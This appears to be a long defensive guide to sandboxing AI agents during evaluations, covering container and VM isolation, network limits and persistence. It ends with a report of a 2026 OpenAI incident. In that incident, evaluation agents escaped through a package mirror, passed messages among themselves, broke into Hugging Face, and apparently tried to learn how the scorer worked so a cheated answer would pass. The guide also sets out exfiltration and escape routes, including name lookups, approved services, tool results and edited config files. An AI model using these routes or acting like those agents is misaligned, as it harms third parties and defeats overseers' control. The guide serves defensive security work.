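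Scorers can have the same problem. If a scorer checks a model's Python function by calling it directly, the function runs in the evaluation process with the researcher's permissions. The scorer should send the function and its tests to the sandbox through `exec`.

Inspect's built-in tools for shell commands, Python, text editing and desktop control require a sandbox, according to UK AISI's *Standard Tools*. Web search and model providers' hosted code runners operate outside the sandbox. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a guide to its Inspect-based platform Hawk, therefore advises people to treat enabling a provider's tool as granting network access.

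Some tools, such as a broker that keeps a database password in the evaluation process, run outside the sandbox for good reason. For every custom tool, a reviewer should look for code that opens files, starts programs or makes network connections without calling `sandbox()`. Running the fake-key test from the SandboxEval section through each tool is also worthwhile.

### From "local" to virtual machines

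The `list_files` code stays the same whichever sandbox the team uses. Inspect calls the component that determines what `exec` does with a command a provider. Inspect includes two providers, and six more are available as separate packages. The table compares the main ones.

| Provider | Where commands run | Kernel that handles them |
|---|---|---|
| `local` | On the same file system as Inspect, under the same user account | The host's |
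| `docker` | In a container | The Docker host's |
| `k8s` | In containers on a Kubernetes cluster | The cluster machine's, unless the team adds gVisor or microVMs |
| `proxmox`, `vagrant` | In a virtual machine | The virtual machine's own |

AISI labels the `local` provider "no sandbox". A command that runs through it can open the same credential file as the researcher, much as in the sales.csv runner. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* advises using it only when the whole evaluation already runs in another sandbox. It is convenient for debugging, but the tools still call a function named `sandbox()`, so someone reading their code can't tell that isolation is missing. A provider chosen when starting a run overrides the one in the task, so a leftover `local` in a launch script could make a task that specifies Docker run without a container.

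With `docker`, each sample gets its own container, so samples can't change each other's files. If the developer supplies no configuration, Inspect uses a standard Python image and turns off the network. The developer can set memory and processor limits in a Compose file, which describes the containers to start. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but not whether security updates are installed. The team has to install those updates for the host's operating system, Docker and the software that starts the containers.

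The `k8s` provider can simulate more complex environments and start or stop containers as demand changes. It moves commands off the researcher's computer, which protects the files there. But it does not automatically isolate the commands more strongly, because containers on the same cluster machine normally share its kernel, possibly with other people's evaluations. The virtual machine providers avoid this shared kernel but require more setup. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* recommends Proxmox, which runs virtual machines, for high-risk evaluations.

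### Tooling, host and network

AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model gets and whether it can run code. Host isolation is meant to keep the model from escaping the sandbox or damaging the host machine. Network isolation controls which outside systems the model can reach.

Keeping the axes separate helps a team avoid adding protection it doesn't need or overlooking protection it does. A virtual machine adds little protection when the model only answers questions, and it doesn't stop an agent with open internet access from sending data out. The table gives one reasonable choice for each of three hypothetical evaluations.

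| Evaluation | Tooling | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering history questions | No tools | No sandbox needed | None |
| Summarising sales.csv | Python only | Container | None |
| Breaking into a practice server | Shell and security tools | Virtual machines | Only between the agent's machine and the practice server |

At UK AISI, a technical lead and a senior person responsible for the evaluation make this decision case by case. They have to consider what the model can do as well as what the task requires. AISI acknowledges that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be or whether it will pursue its own goals. When the toolkit came out in August 2025, AISI was mainly concerned about accidental damage to infrastructure, but it was also running more evaluations that deliberately tested whether agents could escape.

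METR's platform has a simpler, two-level procedure. At `standard`, commands usually run in an ordinary container, and the task's author decides its network access. At `strict`, containers run without special privileges, gVisor or a microVM separates them from the machine's kernel, and the person launching the evaluation decides their network access. METR recommends `strict` for every evaluation that can run under it. This seems a better default than estimating the risk first, because a team that underestimates the model still gets the stronger protection.

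The stronger level breaks some tasks. In one type of microVM that METR uses, 32-bit programs don't run by default, and a browser may fail because it can't create its own sandbox. Another microVM configuration records each program before letting it start. In METR's measurements, this slowed a simple loop from about 410 program starts per second to 35.

When a task can't run at `strict`, METR's platform generally refuses to start it and reports which setting is responsible. It may use gVisor in place of a microVM, but it doesn't switch to an ordinary container without telling the user. This is safer than Bazel's automatic fallback. None of the stronger options supports graphics processors, so the user has to request an exception for a task that needs one, and that part of the task then runs in an ordinary container. If such a task also runs untrusted code, METR suggests compensating by cutting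 off the internet, monitoring the agent more closely, having a person approve its actions or using a dedicated machine.

### Writable host folders

Developers often give a container access to a host folder, called a mount, so they can easily move files in and out. Inspect blocks mounts that would let a Docker sandbox write to the host. UK AISI explains that write access to even one folder could let a malicious agent rewrite the Compose file and give later runs more privileges than the researcher intended.

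Suppose a team shares its evaluation folder with the container so that the agent's sales report appears on the researcher's computer after each run. During the first run, the container keeps the agent from reaching the rest of the computer, but the agent can edit `compose.yaml`, which is also in the shared folder. When the next sample starts, Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox, reads the edited file and uses Docker to start a container with whatever access the file lists. That access might include the researcher's home folder, even though nothing escaped from the first container.

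An agent could cause this without malicious intent, for example by changing the configuration to get a permission it needs to finish its task. AISI also warns that an agent could replace a shared folder with a link to another location, so that a later mount exposes different host files.

A read-only mount solves the problem when the agent only needs to read the data. In this Compose file, `:ro` prevents the container from changing the shared sales folder:

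```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: python:3.12-bookworm
    volumes:
      - ./sales-data:/data:ro
    network_mode: none
    mem_limit: 0.5gb
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    init: true
```

The `command` line keeps the container running between tool calls, and `init` lets it respond to Inspect's shutdown requests. The file turns the network off explicitly because a custom configuration replaces Inspect's defaults.

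Read-only sharing requires fairly recent versions of Docker and the Linux kernel. A shared folder may contain other mounts, such as an external drive, and Inspect checks that the container software can make those read-only too. It also rejects the mount if the container has privileges that could make the mount writable again. Commands in the container can still read everything in a read-only mount, so the team should share only `sales-data`, not a parent folder that also holds passwords or the evaluation's answers.

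The agent can write its report to the container's own disk, and the evaluation process can collect it with Inspect's `read_file()` function. If several containers need to write to the same place, they can use a Docker-managed volume, which doesn't give them access to the researcher's folders. For small inputs, copying is simpler than mounting, since Inspect can copy files into the container before each sample starts.

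A developer can turn the protection off with the `unsafe_allow_writable_host_mounts` setting. The setting applies to every container in the Compose file and also skips the compatibility checks for read-only mounts, so an exception for one folder can weaken the protection of others. The checks cover only mounts, and UK AISI notes that privileged containers, host devices and the Docker socket can still give an agent access to the host.

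### File sizes, long output and timeouts

The evaluation process has to load whatever the sandbox returns, so a program that prints in an endless loop could exhaust the memory of the researcher's machine. By default, Inspect limits file reads to 100 MB and command output to 10 MB.

`read_file()` raises an error if a file is too large. Command output is riskier because the built-in providers keep only the last 10 MB and still report success. Suppose a test suite prints 12 MB, and a scorer counts the lines that begin with `FAILED`. If all the failures appear in the first 2 MB, the scorer counts none and records a pass. With structured output such as JSON, losing the beginning usually makes the rest unreadable, which at least reveals the problem.

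UK AISI recommends having such a command write its output to a file and reading the file with `read_file()`. If the file exceeds the limit, the scorer gets an error instead of a wrong count. Developers can also raise both limits through environment variables, but the machine needs enough memory for all the samples running at once.

Timeouts can also lead to wrong scores, as in HumanEval when the machine is busy. Inspect lets providers report the reason for a timeout, and its Docker provider reports either `command` or `no_response`. A `command` timeout means a timer in the container stopped the program. A `no_response` timeout means Docker didn't respond in time, so the program may have finished or may still be running. A coding benchmark can reasonably count a `command` timeout as a wrong answer, but a `no_response` timeout should end the sample with an error.

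A provider may also run the command up to two more times after a suspected infrastructure failure. Repeating `ls` does no harm, but a command that adds a row to sales.csv could add it two or three times. The developer can prevent this by setting `timeout_retry=False` for commands that are unsafe to repeat.

The returned data is a possible route of attack, because code outside the sandbox processes it. UK AISI said in 2025 that agents might in future use injection attacks to reach Inspect's Python code, and that it was considering countermeasures. Tool authors can reduce the risk by treating everything from the sandbox as untrusted text. They should never execute it, and should avoid file formats that can run code when loaded, such as Python's pickle.

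### Ordinary user accounts inside a container

Many guides recommend running a container's programs under an ordinary account instead of root, the administrator account. This limits the damage from mistakes, since a faulty clean-up command can't delete system files. Using an ordinary account can also keep the agent out of the scorer's files.

An ordinary account isn't enough against a capable model, which UK AISI warns may become root in its own container. The account protects the container only if the kernel and every privileged program inside the container have no exploitable bugs, and no permissions are too broad. A general-purpose image contains hundreds of programs, few of which the evaluation team has checked. In Docker's default setup on Linux, root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host, so an escape as root would be especially serious.

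It is safer to assume that the agent will become root and limit what root can do. Under METR's `strict` level, the agent may be root but has only a few of root's usual powers. METR makes the ordinary account an optional addition.

Teams that use a sandbox should check how their tools access files. `read_file()` uses the sandbox's default account, which may be root even if the agent's shell commands run under an account called `agent`. A custom tool could then show the model a hidden answer file that the model's own commands can't open. To prevent this, the tool should pass `user="agent"` whenever it reads or writes files for the model. Inspect doesn't set this automatically from the tool's configuration.

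### When to use a virtual machine

A container is usually adequate when the model has a modest task, the host is up to date and holds nothing valuable, and the container has no special access. A virtual machine is justified when the evaluation involves hacking or escape attempts, when the model is good at finding security flaws, or when other people's work runs on the same host. The model's ability matters even if the task is harmless, since an agent may take shortcuts nobody asked for.

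UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tests of whether models can get out of containers. AISI runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine so that a successful escape still doesn't reach real infrastructure. In the March 2026 results, advanced models often escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes, but none solved the hardest tests.

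These tests measured what models can do when told to escape, so they don't show how often an agent would try during ordinary work. They do suggest that a team can't assume a container is too hard for a model to escape. AISI expects models to get better at escaping, so a team should reconsider its choice with each new model, even if the evaluation stays the same.

gVisor is a reasonable intermediate option for teams that already use containers, because it keeps most of their workflow. A virtual machine has limits too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by a security company, warns against relying on an ordinary one, which has to share resources with the host so that a person can see its screen and move files in and out.

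Inspect needs a way to send commands to the virtual machine and transfer files, but most tasks don't need a shared clipboard or a direct connection to host folders, so the team can turn those off. For the riskiest evaluations, the team can also run the virtual machine on a separate computer that holds no credentials and has no access to the internal network.

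## How data leaves a sandbox: network limits, tool results and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

A virtual machine keeps the model's code away from the researcher's own files, but it can't protect anything that someone has put inside it. Suppose the user with the sales table runs the code in a container and gives it read access to the whole home folder, which includes the cloud credential file. The model's code opens that file, perhaps because a comment field in sales.csv contained a prompt injection. The user's cloud account is still safe as long as the code can't send the credentials out of the sandbox.

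Exfiltration means moving data to a place its owner did not permit. A key is only a few dozen characters long, so almost any channel out of the sandbox can carry one. The table lists the main channels.

| Exit | How the key would leave | What closes the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | The code sends the key to a stranger's server | No network, or a rule outside the sandbox that blocks unlisted destinations |
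| Name lookup | The code looks up a server name that contains the key | No network, or a name server that does not pass on unlisted names |
| Approved service | The code uploads the key to a site that the rules permit | No network, or a proxy that permits only specific downloads |
| Tool result | The code prints the key, and the harness sends the output to the model's provider | Keeping the credential file out of the sandbox |
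| Another tool | The model copies the key into a web search or an email | Withholding such tools from sessions that handle private data |
| File for the user | The finished report contains the key, or a link that transmits it | Plain file formats, and a check before anyone opens or shares the file |

Network settings affect only the first three rows. Keeping the credential file out of the sandbox, or leaving the key with a broker, protects the key in all six. The sales figures are harder to protect because the code has to read them to summarise them. A company that considers the figures confidential has to block the routes by which data leaves the sandbox.

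### Connections and name lookups

A firewall rule or a missing network device stops a direct connection, as long as the model's code can't change it.

Data can also leave through name lookups, which are easier to overlook. Before a program connects to a server by name, it sends the name to a name server to get the numeric address. If the name server doesn't have the address, it forwards the request, which eventually reaches a server that belongs to the domain's owner, who can read the full name. If the name contains the key, the owner receives it even when a firewall blocks the connection. A developer who blocks connections should therefore also keep the sandbox from using an ordinary name server. A sandbox that connects through a proxy doesn't need one, because the proxy can check each name and then look it up.

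### No network, an allowlist or a proxy

Turning the network off is the simplest option and closes all three network exits. A script that adds up sales figures with Python's standard library still works, but one that needs an extra package fails unless the developer installed the package beforehand. That is hard to arrange for an agent that repairs software, because it often discovers which packages it needs only halfway through the task. Without a network, the agent also can't read online documentation or fetch live data.

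An allowlist permits connections only to listed servers. Dyff, the platform in the SandboxEval section, had a policy that denied all connections except those to a few internal addresses. An allowlist can use numeric addresses, which suit internal servers, or names, which are more practical for large public services because these change their addresses often and share them with other services.

The setup that Apache Magpie documents for Claude Code filters connections by server name. All connections from sandboxed commands go to a relay program on the same machine. The relay reads the server name that a program announces at the start of an encrypted connection and forwards the connection only if that name is on a list of allowed names. This check applies whichever program makes the connection, so Magpie treats the list as the real control and its rules against individual download commands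 as a minor obstacle.

The relay doesn't examine what the program sends. Magpie's list includes `github.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, and both accept uploads. Anyone can open an account with these services, so the model's code could upload the key to a stranger's account without contacting an unlisted server. Where exfiltration is a serious concern, Magpie suggests a second filter in the operating system that allows the same destinations and also covers commands run outside the sandbox, such as GitHub's command-line tool.

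A proxy can distinguish a download from an upload by decrypting the traffic and comparing each full request with its rules. It then encrypts the request again before sending it on. For a package site, the rules could permit downloads of named packages and refuse everything else. They have to be this specific because code in the sandbox could send out a stolen key by including it in the address of a download.

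| Setting | Stranger's server | Upload to an approved service | Cost to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | blocked | blocked | No new packages, documentation or live data |
| Allowlist of destinations | blocked | gets through | Tasks fail when they need an unlisted site |
| Proxy that checks each request | blocked | blocked if the rules are specific enough | Someone has to write rules for each service, and some programs reject the proxy |

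Programs normally reject a proxy that decrypts their traffic, because an attacker could intercept it the same way. The developer has to make the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate, and even then a few programs fail because they accept only the original server's certificate. The proxy also has access to every password that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target.

Developers can often avoid the choice by splitting the work into two stages. Trusted code first downloads the packages and data with the network on, and then the model's code runs with the network off. This suits evaluations and data analysis, where the requirements are mostly known in advance. For a coding agent that has to install packages as it goes, a proxy with narrow rules is worth the effort if the project is confidential.

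### Inspect's Docker settings

A developer can undo Inspect's default of no network without noticing, by writing a Compose file that omits the line `network_mode: none`. Inspect includes that line in the Compose file it generates when the developer doesn't supply one, even if they supply a Dockerfile, which describes how to build the container's image. The build normally does have network access, so packages are best installed then.

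Now suppose the sales summary runs out of memory, and the developer writes a Compose file to raise the limit:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: python:3.12-bookworm
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    init: true
    mem_limit: 1gb
```

A custom file replaces all of Inspect's defaults, so Docker Compose's own default now applies, which UK AISI says is a network with outbound internet access. The new file gives the container more memory, but it also lets the model's code send the key to any server. No error appears, and the summary is the same as before. Adding `network_mode: none` below `mem_limit` turns the network off again. Building the configuration in Python with Inspect's `ComposeConfig` also replaces the defaults.

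The setting applies to one container at a time, so a file with several containers needs the line under each. Containers without a network can't communicate with each other, though, which is a problem for an evaluation in which an agent attacks a practice server. UK AISI recommends an internal network for this:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: agent-tools
    init: true
    command: tail -f /dev/null
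    networks: [practice]
  victim:
    image: practice-server
    networks: [practice]
networks:
  practice:
    internal: true
```

The last line lets the two containers reach each other but not the internet. If either container also joined an ordinary network, a program in it could pass data between the two networks. Containers that share a storage volume can also pass data to each other through it. In UK AISI's example of a shared volume, both containers have networking turned off.

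UK AISI advises leaving out `network_mode` for evaluations that need internet access. Setting it to `bridge` would also provide access, but would connect the container to a network that Docker shares between projects.

The fake-key program from the SandboxEval section can confirm the result. The developer should run it in every container, and again after each change to the Compose file, even one unrelated to the network.

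`network_mode: none` restricts only the processes in the container. Custom tools, scorers and `web_search()` run outside it and keep their network access.

### Tool results, other tools and finished files

If the model's code prints a key, the harness sends it to the model in the tool result, even when the container has no network access. If an outside provider hosts the model, the key has then left the company's machines, and the provider may keep a copy. A network rule can't block this without also cutting the harness off from the model.

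Limits on output size don't help, since Inspect's default of 10 MB leaves room for 250,000 keys of 40 characters each. A harness can search each tool result for known secrets and remove them. This is useful against accidents, such as an error message that includes a database password, but it misses a key the code altered before printing.

A company can avoid sending tool results to a provider by running the model on its own hardware. Hugging Face did this while investigating the breach discussed below, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which included references to stolen credentials. It first tried hosted models, but their safety filters rejected the material, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. It noted as a second benefit that none of the credentials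 left its environment. Few companies have the hardware to run such a large model for everyday work, so keeping secrets out of tool results is usually more practical.

A key in a tool result can also leave through the model's other tools. For example, an attacker can use a prompt injection to get the model to include the key in a web search, which the search tool sends to a search company. The most reliable remedy is to give a session that handles private data no tools that connect to outside services. If the summary has to compare the company's sales with public market figures, one session can collect the market figures and save them to a file, and a second session without web access can read that file along with sales.csv. The second session can't look up anything the first one missed, so the user may have to repeat the process.

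Finally, data can leave in the finished summary. If the model writes it as a web page, the page can include an image whose address contains the key. The user's browser, which has full network access, sends that address when it loads the image. Displaying the summary as plain text, or in a viewer that doesn't load remote content, prevents this. The user may also forward the summary to colleagues or publish it, so it is worth searching for known secrets here too.

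### Why an approved service can become a way out

Developers tend to approve a network destination because they trust whoever runs it, but the server there still receives requests from untrusted code. For example, a company's own package mirror, which stores copies of public software packages, usually has access that the sandbox lacks, such as an internet connection for fetching new packages. If the code can exploit a bug in the mirror, it can use that connection too.

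A mirror can also connect sandboxes to each other. If many runs share a mirror that keeps any trace of their requests, one run can leave data there for another to read, even without internet access or a bug.

A team should therefore maintain an approved service as carefully as a server that faces the internet. It should install security updates promptly and give each run its own read-only credentials. Where possible, it should also fill the mirror in advance and then remove the service's own internet access. For a small task such as the sales summary, a read-only folder of packages serves the same purpose without a server to attack.

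### OpenAI's evaluation of July 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes the evaluation, ExploitGym, as a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

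The agents' containers had no direct internet access, but they could install packages from an internal server that ran JFrog's Artifactory software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that server had internet access only for fetching packages. The agents used this approved service to reach the internet and then Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
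| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices agents with internet access that they should not have |
| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the package service offline, fixes the weaknesses it has found and resumes its evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who caused it |
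| 19 and 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The repairs of early July worked for about a day. OpenAI had fixed the known weaknesses, but the service was still reachable from the sandboxes and had internet access, so one more flaw was enough to open a way out. Staff had also missed an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

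METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. METR notes that the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough to leave messages.

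These figures are approximate. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Their data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the text, but METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions online. METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would reject an answer they had obtained by cheating. The scorer had no such check, so the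 attack couldn't have improved their scores. Both accounts suggest that removing impossible tasks, or letting an agent report that it is stuck without penalty, could help prevent such attacks.

### Consequences for Hugging Face

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers for processing datasets and gained administrator rights on at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

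The damage to customers appears to have been small. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the company's findings in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Even so, Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the affected credentials. It also reported the attack to the police and advised all its users to replace their access tokens.

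Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. An allowlist that permitted connections to Hugging Face would not have prevented this, because both datasets were on the same platform. Only a check on each request, or credentials without write permission, could have blocked the copying.

### Changes at OpenAI and later incidents

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outgoing connections from these research sandboxes and required all of them to run in microVMs. It later removed Artifactory from the environment. Blocking all outgoing connections was the strictest of the three network settings, and OpenAI has since relaxed it for some work. Under the design it described in August, sandboxes can reach only a short list of destinations. High-risk code is not allowed direct or indirect internet access, though some workflows can use a service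 that supplies stored copies of web content.

Two independent layers now enforce the network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so code that gets past the first must still get past the second. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can reach. This is probably the most important change, because the block on direct connections worked in July, and the weakness was in the package service.

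OpenAI has also added alerts for unusually large transfers. These could catch an agent that copies a whole dataset, but a single key would be too small to trigger them. Other monitors check the reasoning that models write before they act. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. But it expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of attack.

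JFrog has since released fixes. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points to the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15, which list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Teams that run their own copy should use that version or a later one, but they shouldn't rely on updates alone, as the July fixes show.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The complaint, which no court has tested, alleges that an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. It also alleges that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected this. An alert should therefore stop a run automatically unless someone decides to let it continue. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a system to end evaluations when staff don't respond to an alert.

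Network filters can have flaws. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR found one in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. The flaw could let data reach an unapproved server through an approved one. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited it, but Vercel had no fix as of 13 October. Until a provider fixes such a flaw, customers can protect a key by keeping it out of the sandbox.

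## A coding experiment that discards all changes between runs

A sandbox without network access can still affect later work through the files it leaves behind. Persistence means an effect continues after the tool call or session that caused it ends. A forgotten scratch file is usually harmless, but a changed start-up file can run a command every time the user opens a terminal.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tests whether a coding agent costs less to run when it has a single tool for executing code instead of its usual set. Claude Code and Codex CLI each attempted 193 tasks nine times, three times with each of three sets of tools. Of these tasks, 100 came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, and 93 were self-contained computations. Even harmless changes left over from earlier runs could have spoiled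 the experiment.

If one attempt had left its solution behind, the next could have reused it. The agents solved almost the same share of tasks with every set of tools, but the costs differed. The single tool ranged from 24.6% cheaper than the cheapest alternative to 14.4% more expensive, although the increase was not statistically significant. Leftover solutions could have produced differences of this size, because an agent that finds one has much less work to do.

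### A read-only base and a disposable write layer

For each SWE-bench task, the harness downloads the project as it was before its developers fixed the problem and installs the Python packages the project needs. The project and the packages then each become the read-only base of an overlay, a file system that combines several folders into one view. The agent can edit the files as usual, but each overlay stores every change in a separate write layer.

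Suppose the project contains `report.py` and `old_test.py`. When the agent edits `report.py`, the overlay copies the file into the write layer and changes only the copy. When the agent deletes `old_test.py`, the overlay adds a marker that hides the file. Any new file the agent creates exists only in the write layer. The base still contains both original files, so deleting the write layer brings them back.

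On Linux, a developer could do this by hand:

```bash
mkdir writes work
fuse-overlayfs -o lowerdir=base,upperdir=writes,workdir=work project
# the agent works in the folder "project"
fusermount -u project
rm -rf writes work
```

`base` is the original folder, `writes` is the write layer, and `work` is the overlay's scratch space. The agent works in `project`, an existing empty folder where the combined view appears. The last two lines remove that view and delete the changes.

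Yang and colleagues discard the write layer each time the agent switches to a different set of tools. The three attempts with each set of tools start from separate container snapshots. Because the base never changes, the harness doesn't have to download the project or install its packages again.

Resetting the project with Git would take less setup, but `git reset` leaves behind files that an earlier run created. It also doesn't undo changes to packages installed outside the project. These leftovers can spoil an experiment, and they become a security problem if a later run executes a file that an earlier run changed.

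The agent must not be able to reach `base` or `writes` directly, because a program running under the same user account could bypass the overlay and change them. The two overlays cover only the project and its packages. Both agents ran with their own sandboxes and approval prompts turned off, so a command could have written to `/tmp` or to a cache in the home folder. A harness that needs a clean state everywhere should put the container's whole file system on a disposable layer or start a new container for every run.

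### History, settings and processes

SWE-bench tasks come from problems that developers have already fixed, so a copy of the repository can include the fix in its Git history. The harness therefore replaces the history with a single commit of only the current files, then deletes Git's other references to old versions and the stored data behind them. Every such commit has the same fixed date, so identical files always produce the same commit ID, and a different ID would mean that something had changed.

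Removing the history mainly protects the experiment, but it also helps security if someone once committed a password. In everyday programming, removing it often does more harm than good, because an agent can learn from the history why a piece of code looks the way it does.

Each run also gets a new configuration folder that contains only the agent's login and the minimum settings. The environment variables `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` and `CODEX_HOME` direct the agents to it. Otherwise, a run could inherit saved conversations, notes or settings from an earlier one, which could reveal a previous solution and spoil the experiment. Inherited settings could also be a security problem, since they can list commands that run automatically.

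Finally, if a run exceeds 60 minutes, its whole process group is killed, as described for HumanEval. Otherwise, a leftover process could slow down the next run or write to its files.

| Measure | What could otherwise carry over | Spoiled experiment | Security problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable write layer | Edited code, changed packages, new files | yes | yes, if a later run executes them |
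| Removal of Git history | The developers' own fix | yes | only if the history contains secrets |
| Fresh configuration folder | Conversations, notes, settings | yes | yes, because settings can start programs |
| Process-group kill | Programs that are still running | yes | yes, because they keep their access |

The harness can't reset the model provider's cache. Providers store the processed beginning of a request for a while and charge less if another request begins with the same text. The agent's standard instructions may therefore cost full price in an early run and less in a later one. Yang and colleagues found no documented way to turn this cache off or limit it to one run, so they adjusted the costs afterwards as if at least the typical discount had applied to every run. They saw no sign that material from one task had reached another through the cache.

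### A changed package cache over three runs

Deleting only the temporary directory can leave a changed package in place for the next run. Suppose a harness installs packages in a new temporary directory for each run, but all the runs share a package cache in the home folder to save time. Some installers save disk space by linking an installed package to the copy in the cache, so editing the installed package also changes the cached copy.

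In run 1, the user asks for monthly sales totals in whole thousands. The agent edits a number-formatting package so that it rounds every figure, and the January total of 12,480 becomes 12,000. The harness then deletes the temporary directory, but the edited package is still in the cache.

In run 2, another user asks for exact totals. The harness installs the package from the cache, and the report shows 12,000 again. No error appears, and nothing in the second user's request or in sales.csv explains the mistake. Before run 3, the developer clears the cache, so the installer downloads the original package.

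| Run | Request | January total if the harness deletes only the temporary directory | January total if it discards all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole thousands | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 | Exact totals | 12,000 (wrong) | 12,480 |
| 3, after clearing the cache | Exact totals | 12,480 | 12,480 |

The problem in run 1 came from a poor choice of which file to edit, not from an attack. If a prompt injection had caused the edit, run 2 would have executed the attacker's code with access to the second user's data, even though that user's own files were harmless.

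Giving each run its own package cache prevents one run from tampering with packages that later runs use, but it means more downloads. A read-only cache that trusted code fills in advance is faster, and installers should copy packages from it instead of linking to them. A disposable write layer over the cache also works, although later runs have to download any packages an agent added again. Checking a package's fingerprint during installation can help detect a tampered download, but an installer may not recheck a copy it has already unpacked.

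### What can outlast a tool call

A package cache is one of several places where a tool call can have a lasting effect. The table groups these places by when the effect appears.

| What remains | When it takes effect | What prevents or removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Background process | Immediately, while the harness does other work | Stopping the whole control group or container |
| Scheduled job | At a set time, perhaps days later | No access to the host's scheduler |
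| Settings or start-up file | When a shell, editor or agent next starts | A block on writing to these files, or a fresh configuration folder |
| Package cache | At the next installation | A read-only cache, or one cache per run |
| Agent's saved memory | In a later session | No saved memory for runs that read untrusted text, or a review of new entries |
| Project file | When a trusted program opens or runs it | A review, and a sandbox for running the project |

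Killing the agent's processes doesn't cancel a scheduled job, because the operating system's scheduler starts a new process at the scheduled time. A start-up file doesn't need a running process either. Blocking writes outside the project, one of NVIDIA's mandatory controls, prevents several forms of persistence. NVIDIA also recommends limiting how long sandboxes stay in use, so that code and secrets don't accumulate in them.

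Saved memory is harder to check because it is ordinary text. Some agents keep notes about a project or the user's preferences, which the harness adds to the model's input in later sessions. If a prompt injection gets the agent to save a false instruction, the model may follow it weeks later, when the web page or file that would explain it is gone. Turning memory off prevents this, but the user then has to repeat useful information in every session.

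Project files are the hardest case because they include the work the user wanted. Some of them specify commands for editors or build tools to run, and outside the sandbox those programs usually have the user's full permissions. A file the agent edits can therefore take effect outside the sandbox without the agent leaving it, as with the edited `compose.yaml` in the Inspect section. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers found in July 2026 that leading coding agents were vulnerable to this kind of problem.

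Blocking the agent from changing these files reduces the risk, but some tasks require changing them, such as repairing a build file. In those cases, the developer should review the changed files before opening the project in a program that could run them.

### How often agents make harmful lasting changes

*SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) tested how safely models work in projects where their actions have lasting effects. Each of its 716 tasks has a project in a Docker container, a reasonable request and a hazard. In 289 tasks, the project's files or a tool's output contain malicious instructions. Another 186 involve no attacker but offer a risky way to do the job. In the remaining 241, a warning in the project, such as a README note, means that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

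SABER records the commands a model runs and the changes they cause. Fixed rules flag known kinds of harm, and a language model judges cases the rules don't cover. The rules found about 70% of the harmful runs. Human reviewers checked 360 of the decisions that involved the language model and agreed with 350.

Across 9,308 runs, the 13 tested models often caused or recommended something harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 54.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 84.7%. These rates exclude runs in which the model failed harmlessly or refused when a safe solution existed, so a model couldn't improve its rate by doing nothing.

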